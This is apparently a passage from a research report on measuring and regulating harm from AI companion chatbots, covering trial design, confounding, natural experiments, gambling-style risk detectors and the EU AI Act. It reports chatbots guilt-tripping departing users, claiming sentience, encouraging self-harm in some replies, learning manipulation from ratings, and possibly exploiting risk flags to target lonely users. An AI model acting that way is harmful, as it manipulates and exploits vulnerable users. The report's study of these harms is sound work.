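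Consent can't always cover every detail, because people will react differently to guilt-inducing goodbyes if they know researchers are studying them. Researchers can tell participants beforehand that the chatbot's style will vary. They can explain the rest afterwards, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they told people which version they had used and offered to delete their data. Even a single message can upset someone. After the farewell experiment, one person wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had reminded them of a former partner who threatened suicide. No trial should assign messages like that to children.

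A small pilot can catch some problems early. Akbulut and colleagues tried their chatbot on 119 people, noticed that it sometimes made conversations more emotional, and rewrote its instructions before the main trial. Kirk and colleagues gave every conversation a button that ended the session and alerted the team. Teenagers in distress may not press a button, so a trial with minors also needs regular check-ins.

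Researchers should write the stopping rules before anyone enrols, and a committee independent of the company should apply them. Reasonable rules would include the following:

- A teenager who self-harms or reports a suicide plan stops using the tested version, as well as seeing a clinician. Researchers keep recording how they are, if they agree, because leaving them out would hide the harm.
- The committee pauses the trial if serious events pile up in one group. If ten of 11 occurred among users of the ordinary version, the chance of a split at least that lopsided against it would be about 0.6% if two equal groups were equally safe.
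- The committee compares wellbeing at fixed dates, such as halfway through. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, so early checks need a stricter threshold than the final one. The threshold for stopping because of harm can be looser than the one for declaring a benefit.
- If the protection clearly works, the trial ends early and every participant gets it.

The company should agree to that last rule in writing before the trial starts, because by the end it will know how much the protection reduces engagement.

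## Estimating effects from usage records and product changes

When a company won't cooperate with a trial, or a harm is too rare or too serious to study by random assignment, researchers have to use records of what people chose to do, or changes a company made for its own reasons. Such studies have found that people who use chatbots for companionship tend to have lower wellbeing, and that forum posts show more distress after a company alters or withdraws a companion. Neither finding establishes that the chatbots had been harming their users.

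### Why heavy users can look harmed

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anybody's mood. Of its 1,000 users, 200 are lonely. Lonely people find it more appealing, so 40% of them use it heavily, compared with 10% of the others. For reasons unrelated to the chatbot, 30% of the lonely users are distressed, compared with 5% of the others.

| | Heavy users | Distressed heavy users | Lighter users | Distressed lighter users |
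|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 80 | 24 | 120 | 36 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 28 (17.5%) | 840 | 72 (8.6%) |

Heavy users are twice as likely as lighter users to be distressed, even though the chatbot had no effect on them. Half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with one in seven of the lighter users. Increasing the sample to a million users wouldn't narrow the gap in distress, but it would make researchers more confident in it.

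If researchers know who is lonely, they can compare heavy and lighter users separately among lonely users and among the rest, and the gap disappears. But suppose they rely on a questionnaire that identifies only 70% of the lonely users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Comparing people with the same questionnaire result and averaging the two comparisons reduces the gap only from 8.9 to 5.7 percentage points. Researchers can therefore truthfully report that they adjusted for loneliness after removing only about a third of the confounding.

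### When the chatbot responds to the user's mood

Adaptive chatbots make confounding harder to remove. If someone is upset on Monday, that changes what the chatbot writes and how long the person stays. Those replies affect how the person feels on Tuesday, which changes Tuesday's replies and use. Because Tuesday's mood is both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use, researchers get the wrong answer whether they adjust for it or ignore it.

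For example, suppose 1,000 similar people start using a chatbot, and chance alone decides which half use it heavily in the first week. Heavy use raises the share who are distressed after that week from 20% to 40%. In the second week, 80% of the distressed people use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the rest, but use in that week has no effect on anyone's distress. By the end of it, 50% of those who were distressed after the first week are still distressed, and 10% of the others have become distressed. The true effect of two heavy weeks is to raise final distress from 18% to 26%.

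| Method | Distress after two heavy weeks | Distress after two light weeks | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 39% | 12% | 27 points |
| Comparing people who felt the same after week one | 50% or 10%, depending on that mood | 50% or 10%, depending on that mood | 0 points |
| Weighting | 26% | 18% | 8 points |

The unadjusted comparison exaggerates the harm because distressed people were more likely to keep using the chatbot heavily. Adjusting for mood after the first week hides the harm completely because the chatbot caused it only by changing that mood.

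Adjustment can also create bias. Two people may be equally distressed after the first week, although one uses the chatbot heavily and the other lightly. The light user's distress probably has another cause, such as a family row, which may continue into the second week. Light users will therefore tend to have more troubles outside the chatbot than equally distressed heavy users, so heavy use may even look protective.

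### Weighting, step by step

The method in the last row of the table is called inverse probability weighting. Epidemiologists use it to study treatments that doctors adjust as patients get better or worse. It has four steps:

1. Divide the records into short periods, such as weeks, and note each person's mood before each period and their use during it.
2. Estimate how likely a person with that history was to use the chatbot as much as they did.
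3. Multiply each person's probabilities across the periods, and give the person a weight of one divided by the result.
4. Compare the final distress of people with different patterns of use, counting each person according to their weight.

In the example, 300 people used the chatbot heavily in the first week without becoming distressed. Of these, 60, or one in five, used it heavily again in the second week. Each of those 60 counts five times, so together they represent all 300. Use in the first week was random, so it affects every weight equally. The weighted group has the mix of moods it would have had if everyone who used the chatbot heavily in the first week had kept doing so.

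Weighting gives the right answer only under demanding conditions:

- The records include everything that affects both use and later distress. An unrecorded family row can still mislead the researchers.
- People with every kind of history sometimes use the chatbot heavily and sometimes don't. If someone had only a 2% chance of doing what they did, they count 50 times, and a few such people can determine the result.
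- Researchers estimate the probabilities well and measure mood often enough. A weekly survey will miss a cycle that takes one night.
- "Heavy use" means roughly the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful when the chatbot treats people differently.

A company could meet the first condition more easily when studying replies than when studying hours of use. A chatbot's reply depends on its input and a random draw, so a user's private troubles can influence the reply only through the input. If the company has kept the full input, it can run the same version of the chatbot 100 times from the same point and count how often the chatbot pleads with the user to stay. That count gives the probability needed in step 2. Researchers could then compare people who happened to receive a plea with people who happened to receive a plain goodbye at similar points in a conversation. This comparison would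 not cover situations in which the chatbot always pleads.

### Surveys and posts from companion users

The 2025 survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues linked companionship use to lower wellbeing and found no sign that such use made up for a lack of close friends or relatives. The survey accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. About half had used it for over a year. The survey therefore left out people who felt worse after a week and quit, and any who felt better and stopped needing it. The 237 people who shared their chats had to install a browser extension and chose which conversations to share. In this smaller group, more intensive use was no longer associated with higher wellbeing.

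*Living with AI Companions*, by most of the same team, surveyed the users again about a year later. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those using it intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. The link with earlier use was very small. Intensity one standard deviation above average at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

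Surveying people twice leaves cause and effect uncertain here, because the second survey measured use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time. Unhappiness could have caused both the heavy use and the lack of company. The 439 people who returned had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, but had used the chatbot less intensively. The team corrected for these differences statistically, but the correction can't fully make up for the missing follow-up data on heavy users who dropped out.

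Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead of surveys. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They compared them with users of forums about general-purpose chatbots, voice assistants, and pets or films. To make the groups similar, they used people's earlier posts to estimate how likely each was to become a Replika user, then compared people with similar estimates.

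After joining the forums, the Replika users wrote more about other people, but also used more language associated with grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison with similar people makes this better evidence than a single survey. But a break-up that someone never mentioned on Reddit could have led them both to Replika and to sadder posts. Users may also have started using the app long before their first forum post, and people who post about their Replika are probably more attached to it than most users. Some of the grief may have been a reaction to Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, since the team looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards.

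### Chat logs from people who report harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A language model sorted the messages into 28 types. In all but one person's log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages.

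The researchers recruited many of these people through a support group and some through journalists, and they excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study therefore can't show how common such harm is. It also has no logs from similar people who came to no harm, so it can't show which features of the conversations were dangerous. Romance, for example, is common in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues found romantic role-play in 68% of the sessions that Character.AI users shared with them. A future study could compare logs from harmed users with logs from similar unharmed users.

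Conversations with romantic messages may be longer because the messages keep people talking, or because attached people both write romantic messages and stay longer. Rerunning the chatbot from the same points in those conversations would help separate these explanations, at least for the chatbot's own messages.

Some of the findings don't need a comparison group, because a reply that encourages or facilitates self-harm is a failure whether or not it changes what happens next. Moore and colleagues checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

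### Before and after a product change

When a company changes its product for everyone on the same day, users' moods don't decide who is affected. Researchers can compare the affected users before and after the change, then subtract the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (after − before, affected users) − (after − before, comparison users)

Suppose an app removes a feature in one country, and the share of distressed users there rises from 20% to 26%. In a country that kept the feature, the share rises from 18% to 21%. The estimated effect of removing the feature is an increase of 3 percentage points (6 − 3). This assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, which is more believable if the two shares moved together in earlier months. The *Heroes of the Storm* study of loot boxes had no such comparison group.

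Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 is the best-known case. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the company removed the feature worldwide without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change, but had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. A different Replika update produced no similar rise.

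This is strong evidence that the removal upset people in the forums, but weaker evidence that it worsened their mental health. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, but the first figure represents only four posts. Total posts also rose from 93 a day to 374. If upset users began posting more while contented ones stayed quiet, the share of distressed posts would rise even if nobody's mental health had changed. Following the same accounts before and after the removal would be a better test.

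In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 such events, including shutdowns, new content filters and age restrictions. They had enough data to analyse 19, using about 7.1 million forum posts and comments. For each event, they projected the trend of the previous 90 days forward and compared it with what people wrote over roughly the next two weeks. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes.

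On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the range of plausible values included a slight fall. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%. Expressions of suicidal thoughts increased more when a change removed or restricted something people relied on for the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

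Do and colleagues generally included an event only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or cut users off from the companion altogether. Their sample therefore likely left out changes that people welcomed or ignored, so the averages probably overstate how upsetting a typical change is. They found no clear difference for events that directly affected vulnerable groups, such as minors, but only nine of the 30 events did so, and the analysis combined everyone's posts in each forum.

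### Grief, warnings and switching

People can be distressed when a chatbot is withdrawn, whether it had been good or bad for them. Smokers feel worse in their first days without cigarettes, and people also feel worse after losing a good friend. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. After each update, people wrote more negatively, and more often described the change as a loss and wanted the old version back. These reactions don't show how people would have fared if they had never used the product.

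As in a trial, researchers can wait for the grief to fade or study newcomers. With a product change, they could compare people who joined shortly before it with people who joined afterwards, although publicity about the change may attract a different kind of user.

Announcing a product change in advance can also distort the baseline for measuring its effect. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. In the weeks between, some users might have left, and others might have used the app more while they could. A study of the ban should therefore use the months before the announcement as its baseline.

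Users may also switch to another product when one is withdrawn. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites research in which people responded to such losses by saving their records, building private servers and moving to successor platforms. If half the users of a withdrawn chatbot switch to another within a week, a study that finds no improvement may only show that the two chatbots have similar effects. Researchers need to ask about every chatbot a person uses.

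*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that when a company retires a model, everyone loses it at once. This leaves no unaffected users of that product, so researchers must compare them with another product's customers, who may be different kinds of people.

### Comparing users around an age cut-off

An age limit creates a comparison group automatically. People who turned 18 last month can use the open-ended chat and people who turn 18 next month officially can't, but the two groups are otherwise similar. Researchers plot distress against age in months, fit a line on each side of 18, and measure any jump between the lines at the cut-off.

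False ages make the jump smaller. Suppose that 50% of people just over 18 use the chat, but so do 30% of those just under. If 12% of the older group are distressed and 11% of the younger, then:

effect of use = jump in distress ÷ jump in use = 1 point ÷ 0.20 = 5 points

The estimate applies only to people who obey the limit. The most attached teenagers may be the ones who get around it, and the study would miss any effect on them. Researchers also need true birth dates, from a survey or school records, because teenagers who lie about their age will appear in the app's records as adults. An unusually large number of accounts registered as just over 18 would suggest that this is happening.

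This calculation assumes that turning 18 affects distress only through the app. But many people also leave school or gain the right to buy alcohol or gamble at around that age. Researchers can check whether distress already jumped at 18 before the limit existed and, if so, subtract that jump. Even a simple comparison would need about 16,000 people on each side to reliably detect a difference between 11% and 12%. The result would describe the effect of a short delay on 17-year-olds and may not apply to 13-year-olds.

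Do and colleagues included Character.AI's limits on minors in their list of events, and they cite research in which losing access distressed some users. But their forum analysis did not compare people just above and below 18, so it can't show whether the limits protected anyone.

### Teen modes and outages

A teen mode allows researchers to combine the two methods by comparing teenagers with young adults before and after its launch. ChatGPT for Teens arrived shortly before many schools reopened. The new term would affect 15-year-olds' sleep and mood far more than those of 25-year-olds, so researchers using a simple comparison could mistake the effects of returning to school for effects of the teen mode. To correct for this, they should subtract the change in the gap between the two age groups over the same period of the previous year. OpenAI's gradual rollout of the features would also help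 if the company recorded when each account received them and if the order was unrelated to how people were using ChatGPT.

Outages are useful because they come without warning. If an app fails at 11pm in London, researchers could check whether its users there go to sleep earlier or message their friends more than on other nights. Users in places where it is mid-afternoon could serve as a comparison for general reactions to the failure, though not for sleep. But outages may be more likely on busy nights, when something unusual is happening. People can also switch to a different chatbot within seconds, and their behaviour during one evening without the app is weak evidence about the effects of using it for a year.

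### The data researchers need and their rights to it

Both Character.AI surveys list as a limitation that the researchers couldn't see when the company had changed its models or moderation rules. A company could provide a dated list of changes with little effort, and the list would reveal almost nothing about individual users. Researchers could answer more questions with other records, but those are more sensitive.

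| Record | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Dates of every change, including announcements and reversals | Find natural experiments and choose a fair "before" period |
| Times of use for each account, including accounts that people later abandoned | Study people who quit as well as those who stayed |
| The chatbot's full input and exact version for a sample of replies | Work out how likely each kind of reply was |
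| Which version each user received in past A/B tests | Compare the later wellbeing of groups that the company had already randomised |
| Stated age, estimated age and any age checks | Measure how many minors get around a limit |

Records of past A/B tests are probably the most valuable, because they avoid most of the problems in this section. If a company tested a chatbot that pleaded with users to stay when they said goodbye, and gave it to 10,000 randomly chosen users last spring, researchers could survey those users and the comparison group now. The company would only need to send the invitations and, with each person's consent, tell the researchers which version that person had received.

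Companies could provide some of this without handing over private conversations. Moore and colleagues recommend that they share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want the reports to include borderline cases, where use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Such cases would help fill the gap left by studying only people who come forward.

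Researchers have some legal routes to data in the EU, though none was designed for this work. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society, including risks to minors and to mental health. They can request data only from services the European Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most companion apps are far too small, and even a large chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

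EU data protection law also lets people request a copy of their own personal data, which they can then give to researchers. Volunteers can share records in other ways too. In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers looked at ChatGPT's list of participants' recent conversations, which covered all their devices, to check whether they had broken their promise to stop. Donated records come only from people willing to donate, and they are unlikely to show which test version a person was assigned to.

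## Monitoring a live service for users at risk

A company can search its own usage records for people in trouble while the service is running, whereas outside researchers have to ask for those records. Online gambling operators have done this for years, and Britain requires them to. Their detectors find most customers with serious problems but also flag many who have none. Chatbot companies have a harder task because the crises they are looking for are much rarer.

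### What gambling operators look for

Under the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rules, British online gambling operators must monitor seven kinds of indicator from the day a customer opens an account. These are total spending, patterns of spending, time spent, gambling behaviour, what customers tell staff, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account details such as payment methods. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) lists examples such as chasing losses, growing deposits, overnight play and leaving winnings in the account. Researchers also look for cancelled withdrawals, when a player asks for their winnings and then changes their mind.

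*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a points system that five large operators helped to develop from such signs. Each of nine markers scores 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more leads to some kind of intervention. One marker compares yesterday's deposit with the customer's average over the past six months. When researchers applied the system to a sports betting site, fewer than 1% of customers scored high enough for an intervention on an average day. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, describe this daily figure as the share of customers who ever scored that high. They suspect that the thresholds are too high or the markers poorly chosen, because surveys find problems in a much larger share of online gamblers. CEN's *Online gambling* (2025), a voluntary European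 standard on markers of harm, sets no thresholds, so operators still choose their own.

In Britain, a gambling operator's response to a flag depends on how strong the signs are. For mild ones, it might suggest a deposit limit or show the customer what they have spent. Stronger steps include a phone call, a compulsory limit, an enforced break and, finally, account closure. If the signs are strong, the operator must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonuses. It must also act automatically, have a person review each case and let the customer contest the decision.

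Operators also have to check that they contact at least as many customers as published problem gambling rates would suggest. The rule discourages operators from setting thresholds so high that they flag almost nobody.

### How well the models predict

Many operators now use statistical models instead of simple point scores. Researchers test such models by asking customers the PGSI questions and checking whether account records predict the answers. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen other customer. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

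In the University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, models based on the accounts of 1,470 Australian customers had an AUC of about 0.75. They identified 65% to 76% of high-risk customers, but only 33% to 50% of the customers they flagged were at high risk. Thirty days of records worked about as well as six months, but adding two survey answers, about satisfaction with gambling and the number of betting accounts held, raised the AUC to 0.85.

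Monthly totals can miss users at risk. Auer and Griffiths studied 945 casino customers and found that problem gamblers had deposited less over the previous month than other customers (€432 against €631), probably because many had taken a break from gambling. But they deposited more per session and more often added money partway through a session. Total hours could similarly miss a chatbot user who binges for three nights and then deletes the app for the rest of the month.

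Models also need maintenance as customers' behaviour changes. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* reports that models for a Quebec gambling site identified about 82% of problem gamblers, both at first and in a new sample 30 months later. However, *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers' behaviour had shifted and the models' thresholds needed recalibrating. Distinguishing problem gamblers from other customers may also have been fairly easy. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) points out that customers qualified for the first Quebec sample with a single bet in 12 months, so many of those without problems were probably barely active.

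Most models detect harm that has already happened. Only 13 of the 31 academic studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed tried to forecast anything, usually no further than the next day.

### Candidate signals for chatbots

Most of the gambling signals have an obvious counterpart in a chatbot's logs.

| Signal in chatbot logs | Gambling counterpart | Reason to think it matters |
|---|---|---|
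| Far more hours than most users | Long sessions | Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial finished lonelier and more dependent, though use may not have been the cause |
| Frequent use at 2am | Overnight play | The link with problem gambling, and the obvious cost in sleep |
| Deleting the app or cancelling, then returning | Repeated breaks from gambling | Dependence questionnaires ask about failed attempts to cut down |
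| Rising spending | Rising deposits | The link with problem gambling |
| Saying that there is nobody else to talk to | Telling staff about troubles | OpenAI treats exclusive attachment as a warning sign |

Of these, time spent has the most direct support from research on chatbot users. A company should treat the others as guesses until it has tested them on its own service. Identical behaviour can also mean different things, a point Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) stress about gamblers in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*. For example, a nurse on night shifts and a teenager who can't sleep may have the same usage log. And if an app pleads with everyone who says goodbye, users who then stay may be doing so more because of the app's design than because they are vulnerable.

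To test the signals, a company could survey a random sample of users about their mood, sleep and relationships, then survey them again three months later. It could then check whether the signals in the first month's logs predicted who got worse. The company should repeat the test after major updates.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis or of emotional reliance in a given week. Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. The headcounts below are based on that figure.

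| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to look for matching conversations. The results are not diagnoses, and OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change considerably. It says it accepted some false positives to catch more real cases.

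The announcement gives no error rates for the detection system, which matter a great deal for anything this rare. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), most of the 0.07% would be false alarms. If it missed half of the real cases, the true figure could be higher than 0.07%.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 3.6%, if they were different people each week. The weekly rates can't be compared directly with Sharma and colleagues' finding that one in 300 Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, because that study counted conversations and used a different definition.

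None of these figures shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will mention their symptoms to a chatbot. The rate of such conversations could rise because the chatbot improved and people confided in it more, or fall because it drove distressed people away.

Attachment to ChatGPT is slightly different because people can only become attached to it by using it, but the figure doesn't show whether the attachment leaves them worse off.

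### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 0.15% are in crisis. A detector catches 90% of the users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only 12% of flagged users are in crisis, so treating a flag as a diagnosis would usually be wrong. A flag is still informative, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be in crisis as the average user. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than about 0.14% of users who are not in crisis.

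This problem doesn't show up in accuracy figures. Ghaharian and colleagues quote gambling companies that advertise accuracy of 80% to over 90%. They point out that if 10% of customers have a gambling problem, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. In the chatbot example, a model that flags nobody would be 99.85% accurate.

People may also accept a detector without realising how often it would be wrong. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge hypothetical detectors. Their answers suggested that a detector should catch at least about 74% of people with gambling problems and correctly clear at least 69% of the rest. The researchers deliberately left out how common gambling problems are. A detector that only just met these minimums would flag more than 300,000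 of the million chatbot users, and over 99% of those flags would be wrong.

False alarms also accumulate. If the detector runs every week and its mistakes are independent, about 41% of users who are never in crisis will get at least one false flag within a year.

A second check on the flagged users can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so 55% are right, but the number of at-risk users missed rises from 150 to 285. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the two checks may make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a user who is writing a novel about suicide.

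The company should therefore match the strength of its response to its confidence that a user is at risk, as British gambling operators must. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but locking their accounts or calling the police would do a lot, and might lead people in real distress to keep quiet.

### Measuring the service instead of the person

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge individuals can still help to show whether a company depends on vulnerable users. The simplest measure is a concentration ratio:

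concentration ratio = flagged users' share of time or revenue ÷ their share of all users

If flagged users are 1% of all users and provide 5% of the revenue, the ratio is 5. In the Austrian survey of in-game spending, the ratio was about 3.8 for pupils with probable gambling disorder. Services with a high ratio deserve a closer look, but a high ratio doesn't establish exploitation, since lonely people may get more out of a companion than others do.

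The ratio is easy to get wrong. If long hours are one of the signals that lead to a flag, flagged users will account for a lot of the time by definition. A detector that reads only the text can have the same problem, because heavy users give it more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who writes ten messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, compared with nearly 10% for someone who writes 1,000. The company can avoid this by checking the same number of messages from each user.

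False alarms, by contrast, lower the ratio. If people in crisis use the chatbot six times as much as everyone else, but only 12% of the flagged group are in crisis, the measured ratio will be only about 1.6. Reviewing a sample of flags by hand would show how much to correct for this.

The second measure is whether each product update raises engagement most among flagged users. For each A/B test, a company would only need to report results separately for users flagged beforehand. If a new version raises weekly use from 300 to 330 minutes among flagged users and from 60 to 66 minutes among the rest, use rises by 10% in both groups, but by 30 minutes for flagged users and six for the others. The company should therefore report the change in both percentages and minutes.

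A larger rise among flagged users is a reason to delay the update and investigate, but it isn't proof of harm, because a better response to someone in crisis may well prolong the conversation. A short wellbeing survey of the two test groups, or a paired audit of the two versions, would help explain the rise.

Chatbot companies could also borrow the British check on the number of interventions. If an anonymous survey found that 2% of users couldn't control their use, but the company had offered help to only 0.05%, its thresholds would almost certainly be too high.

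### Privacy, profit and misuse

Gambling operators mostly analyse bets and payments, whereas a chatbot company would be analysing what people write about their marriages, illnesses and suicidal thoughts. Users who know this may stop confiding. The company can limit the intrusion by starting with usage times and payments, deleting flags after a few weeks, and showing them only to staff who need them. The concentration ratio can be calculated from group totals without anyone seeing users' names, but it is harder to help a particular person in crisis without knowing which account is theirs.

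The company also has a conflict of interest, because a detector that works may reduce its revenue. It chooses the signals and thresholds, and narrower definitions of risk make its figures look better. Marionneau and colleagues found one commercial gambling tool that lets operators customise what counts as problematic behaviour. British rules haven't removed the conflict. Ghaharian and colleagues cite a £0.7 million fine for Corbett Bookmakers, whose failings included missing the possible risk to a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days.

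Marionneau and colleagues suggest that the best solution may be a single monitoring system for all operators, run by an independent authority. For chatbots, this would mean collecting millions of people's private conversations in one place, which seems worse than the problem. A better option is for an outside auditor to simulate conversations on ordinary accounts, including some that show signs of crisis, and publish how many of those the company's detector catches and how many of the others it wrongly flags.

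A detector that finds vulnerable people can also help a company target them. Marionneau and colleagues describe a gambling product, Bet Buddy, whose makers offer the same customer-sorting algorithm for protective interventions, promotions and customer retention. The law firm DLA Piper argues that Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits adjusting odds or bonuses when a player shows markers of harm.

A company can misuse risk flags without meaning to. If it adds a note such as "lonely, very attached" to a chatbot's memory so that it responds more carefully, and then trains the chatbot on engagement, the chatbot can learn to use the note to target lonely users. The company should exclude flagged users' conversations and ratings from engagement training. It should also keep their flags out of the systems that choose notifications and offers, except to turn those messages off. The auditor could test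 this too, by comparing the notifications and offers sent to the simulated users in crisis with those sent to the other simulated users.

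## Setting the threshold of significant harm

A company or regulator with perfect measurements would still have to decide how much harm is too much. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative and exploitative AI systems, but only if they cause "significant harm" or are reasonably likely to. The Act doesn't define the phrase or set a numerical threshold. Studies can show how many users an app leaves worse off, by how much and for how long, but calling the harm significant is partly a value judgement.

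### The two prohibitions in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking either can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide each prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold for the prohibition to apply.

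| Condition | (a) Manipulation | (b) Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use | Same |
| Conduct | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The system materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | The system materially distorts behaviour |
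| Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Same |

The Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour as well as those with that aim, so nobody has to prove that the company intended it. The European Commission reads "purposefully" in (a) as describing what the technique objectively does, although the word seems to require intent. It gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation gets good ratings from people during training. This happened in the experiment with gullible simulated users. However, a provider that has taken proper precautions is not in breach if the manipulation is incidental.

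Exploitation under (b) is easier to prove in one respect, since an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people already have less of this ability. But (b) covers only the three listed sources of vulnerability. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. A lonely 15-year-old is therefore protected under (b) because of their age, while a lonely 45-year-old usually has to rely on (a), unless they have a long-term mental impairment that counts as a disability.

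The choice between the two prohibitions also depends on whether the chatbot targets a protected group. If it uses the same manipulative technique on everyone, such as pleading with every user not to leave, the European Commission would normally apply (a), while taking account of the greater effect on vulnerable users. Prohibition (b) applies if the chatbot aims the technique at a protected group, for example if it undermines the confidence of teenagers only.

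Both prohibitions require a plausible causal link from the system's conduct to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The harm need not have happened yet. An authority also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events the company could not have known about.

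"Plausible" is a lower standard than most scientists would set, so an authority could probably act without a randomised trial. But a survey linking heavy use to unhappiness should not be enough.

### What makes harm significant

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and borrows several factors from other EU laws for judging whether harm is significant:

- **Severity:** how bad the harm is, judged by effects that others can observe.
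- **Context and cumulative effect:** the person's existing state, and what many small actions add up to.
- **Scale and intensity:** how many people the system affects, and how strongly.
- **Vulnerability:** harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a child, an older person or a disabled person.
- **Duration and reversibility:** lasting or irreversible harm usually counts. Brief, reversible harm may not, unless it happens often.

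These factors have no weights, so a mild harm to a million people could rank above or below a severe harm to ten.

Two of the European Commission's examples are close to this report's subject. One is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or violence. The other is a game that studies each child's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The possible harms to the child include lost sleep, poor concentration, falling marks and social difficulties.

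But the Commission also describes a human-like companion that increases engagement and is not likely to cause significant harm. This permitted companion avoids other manipulative practices and doesn't foster unhealthy attachment. Both companions are human-like and raise engagement, so the main difference is whether people end up dependent or otherwise harmed, and a company can't tell from its list of features which kind it has built.

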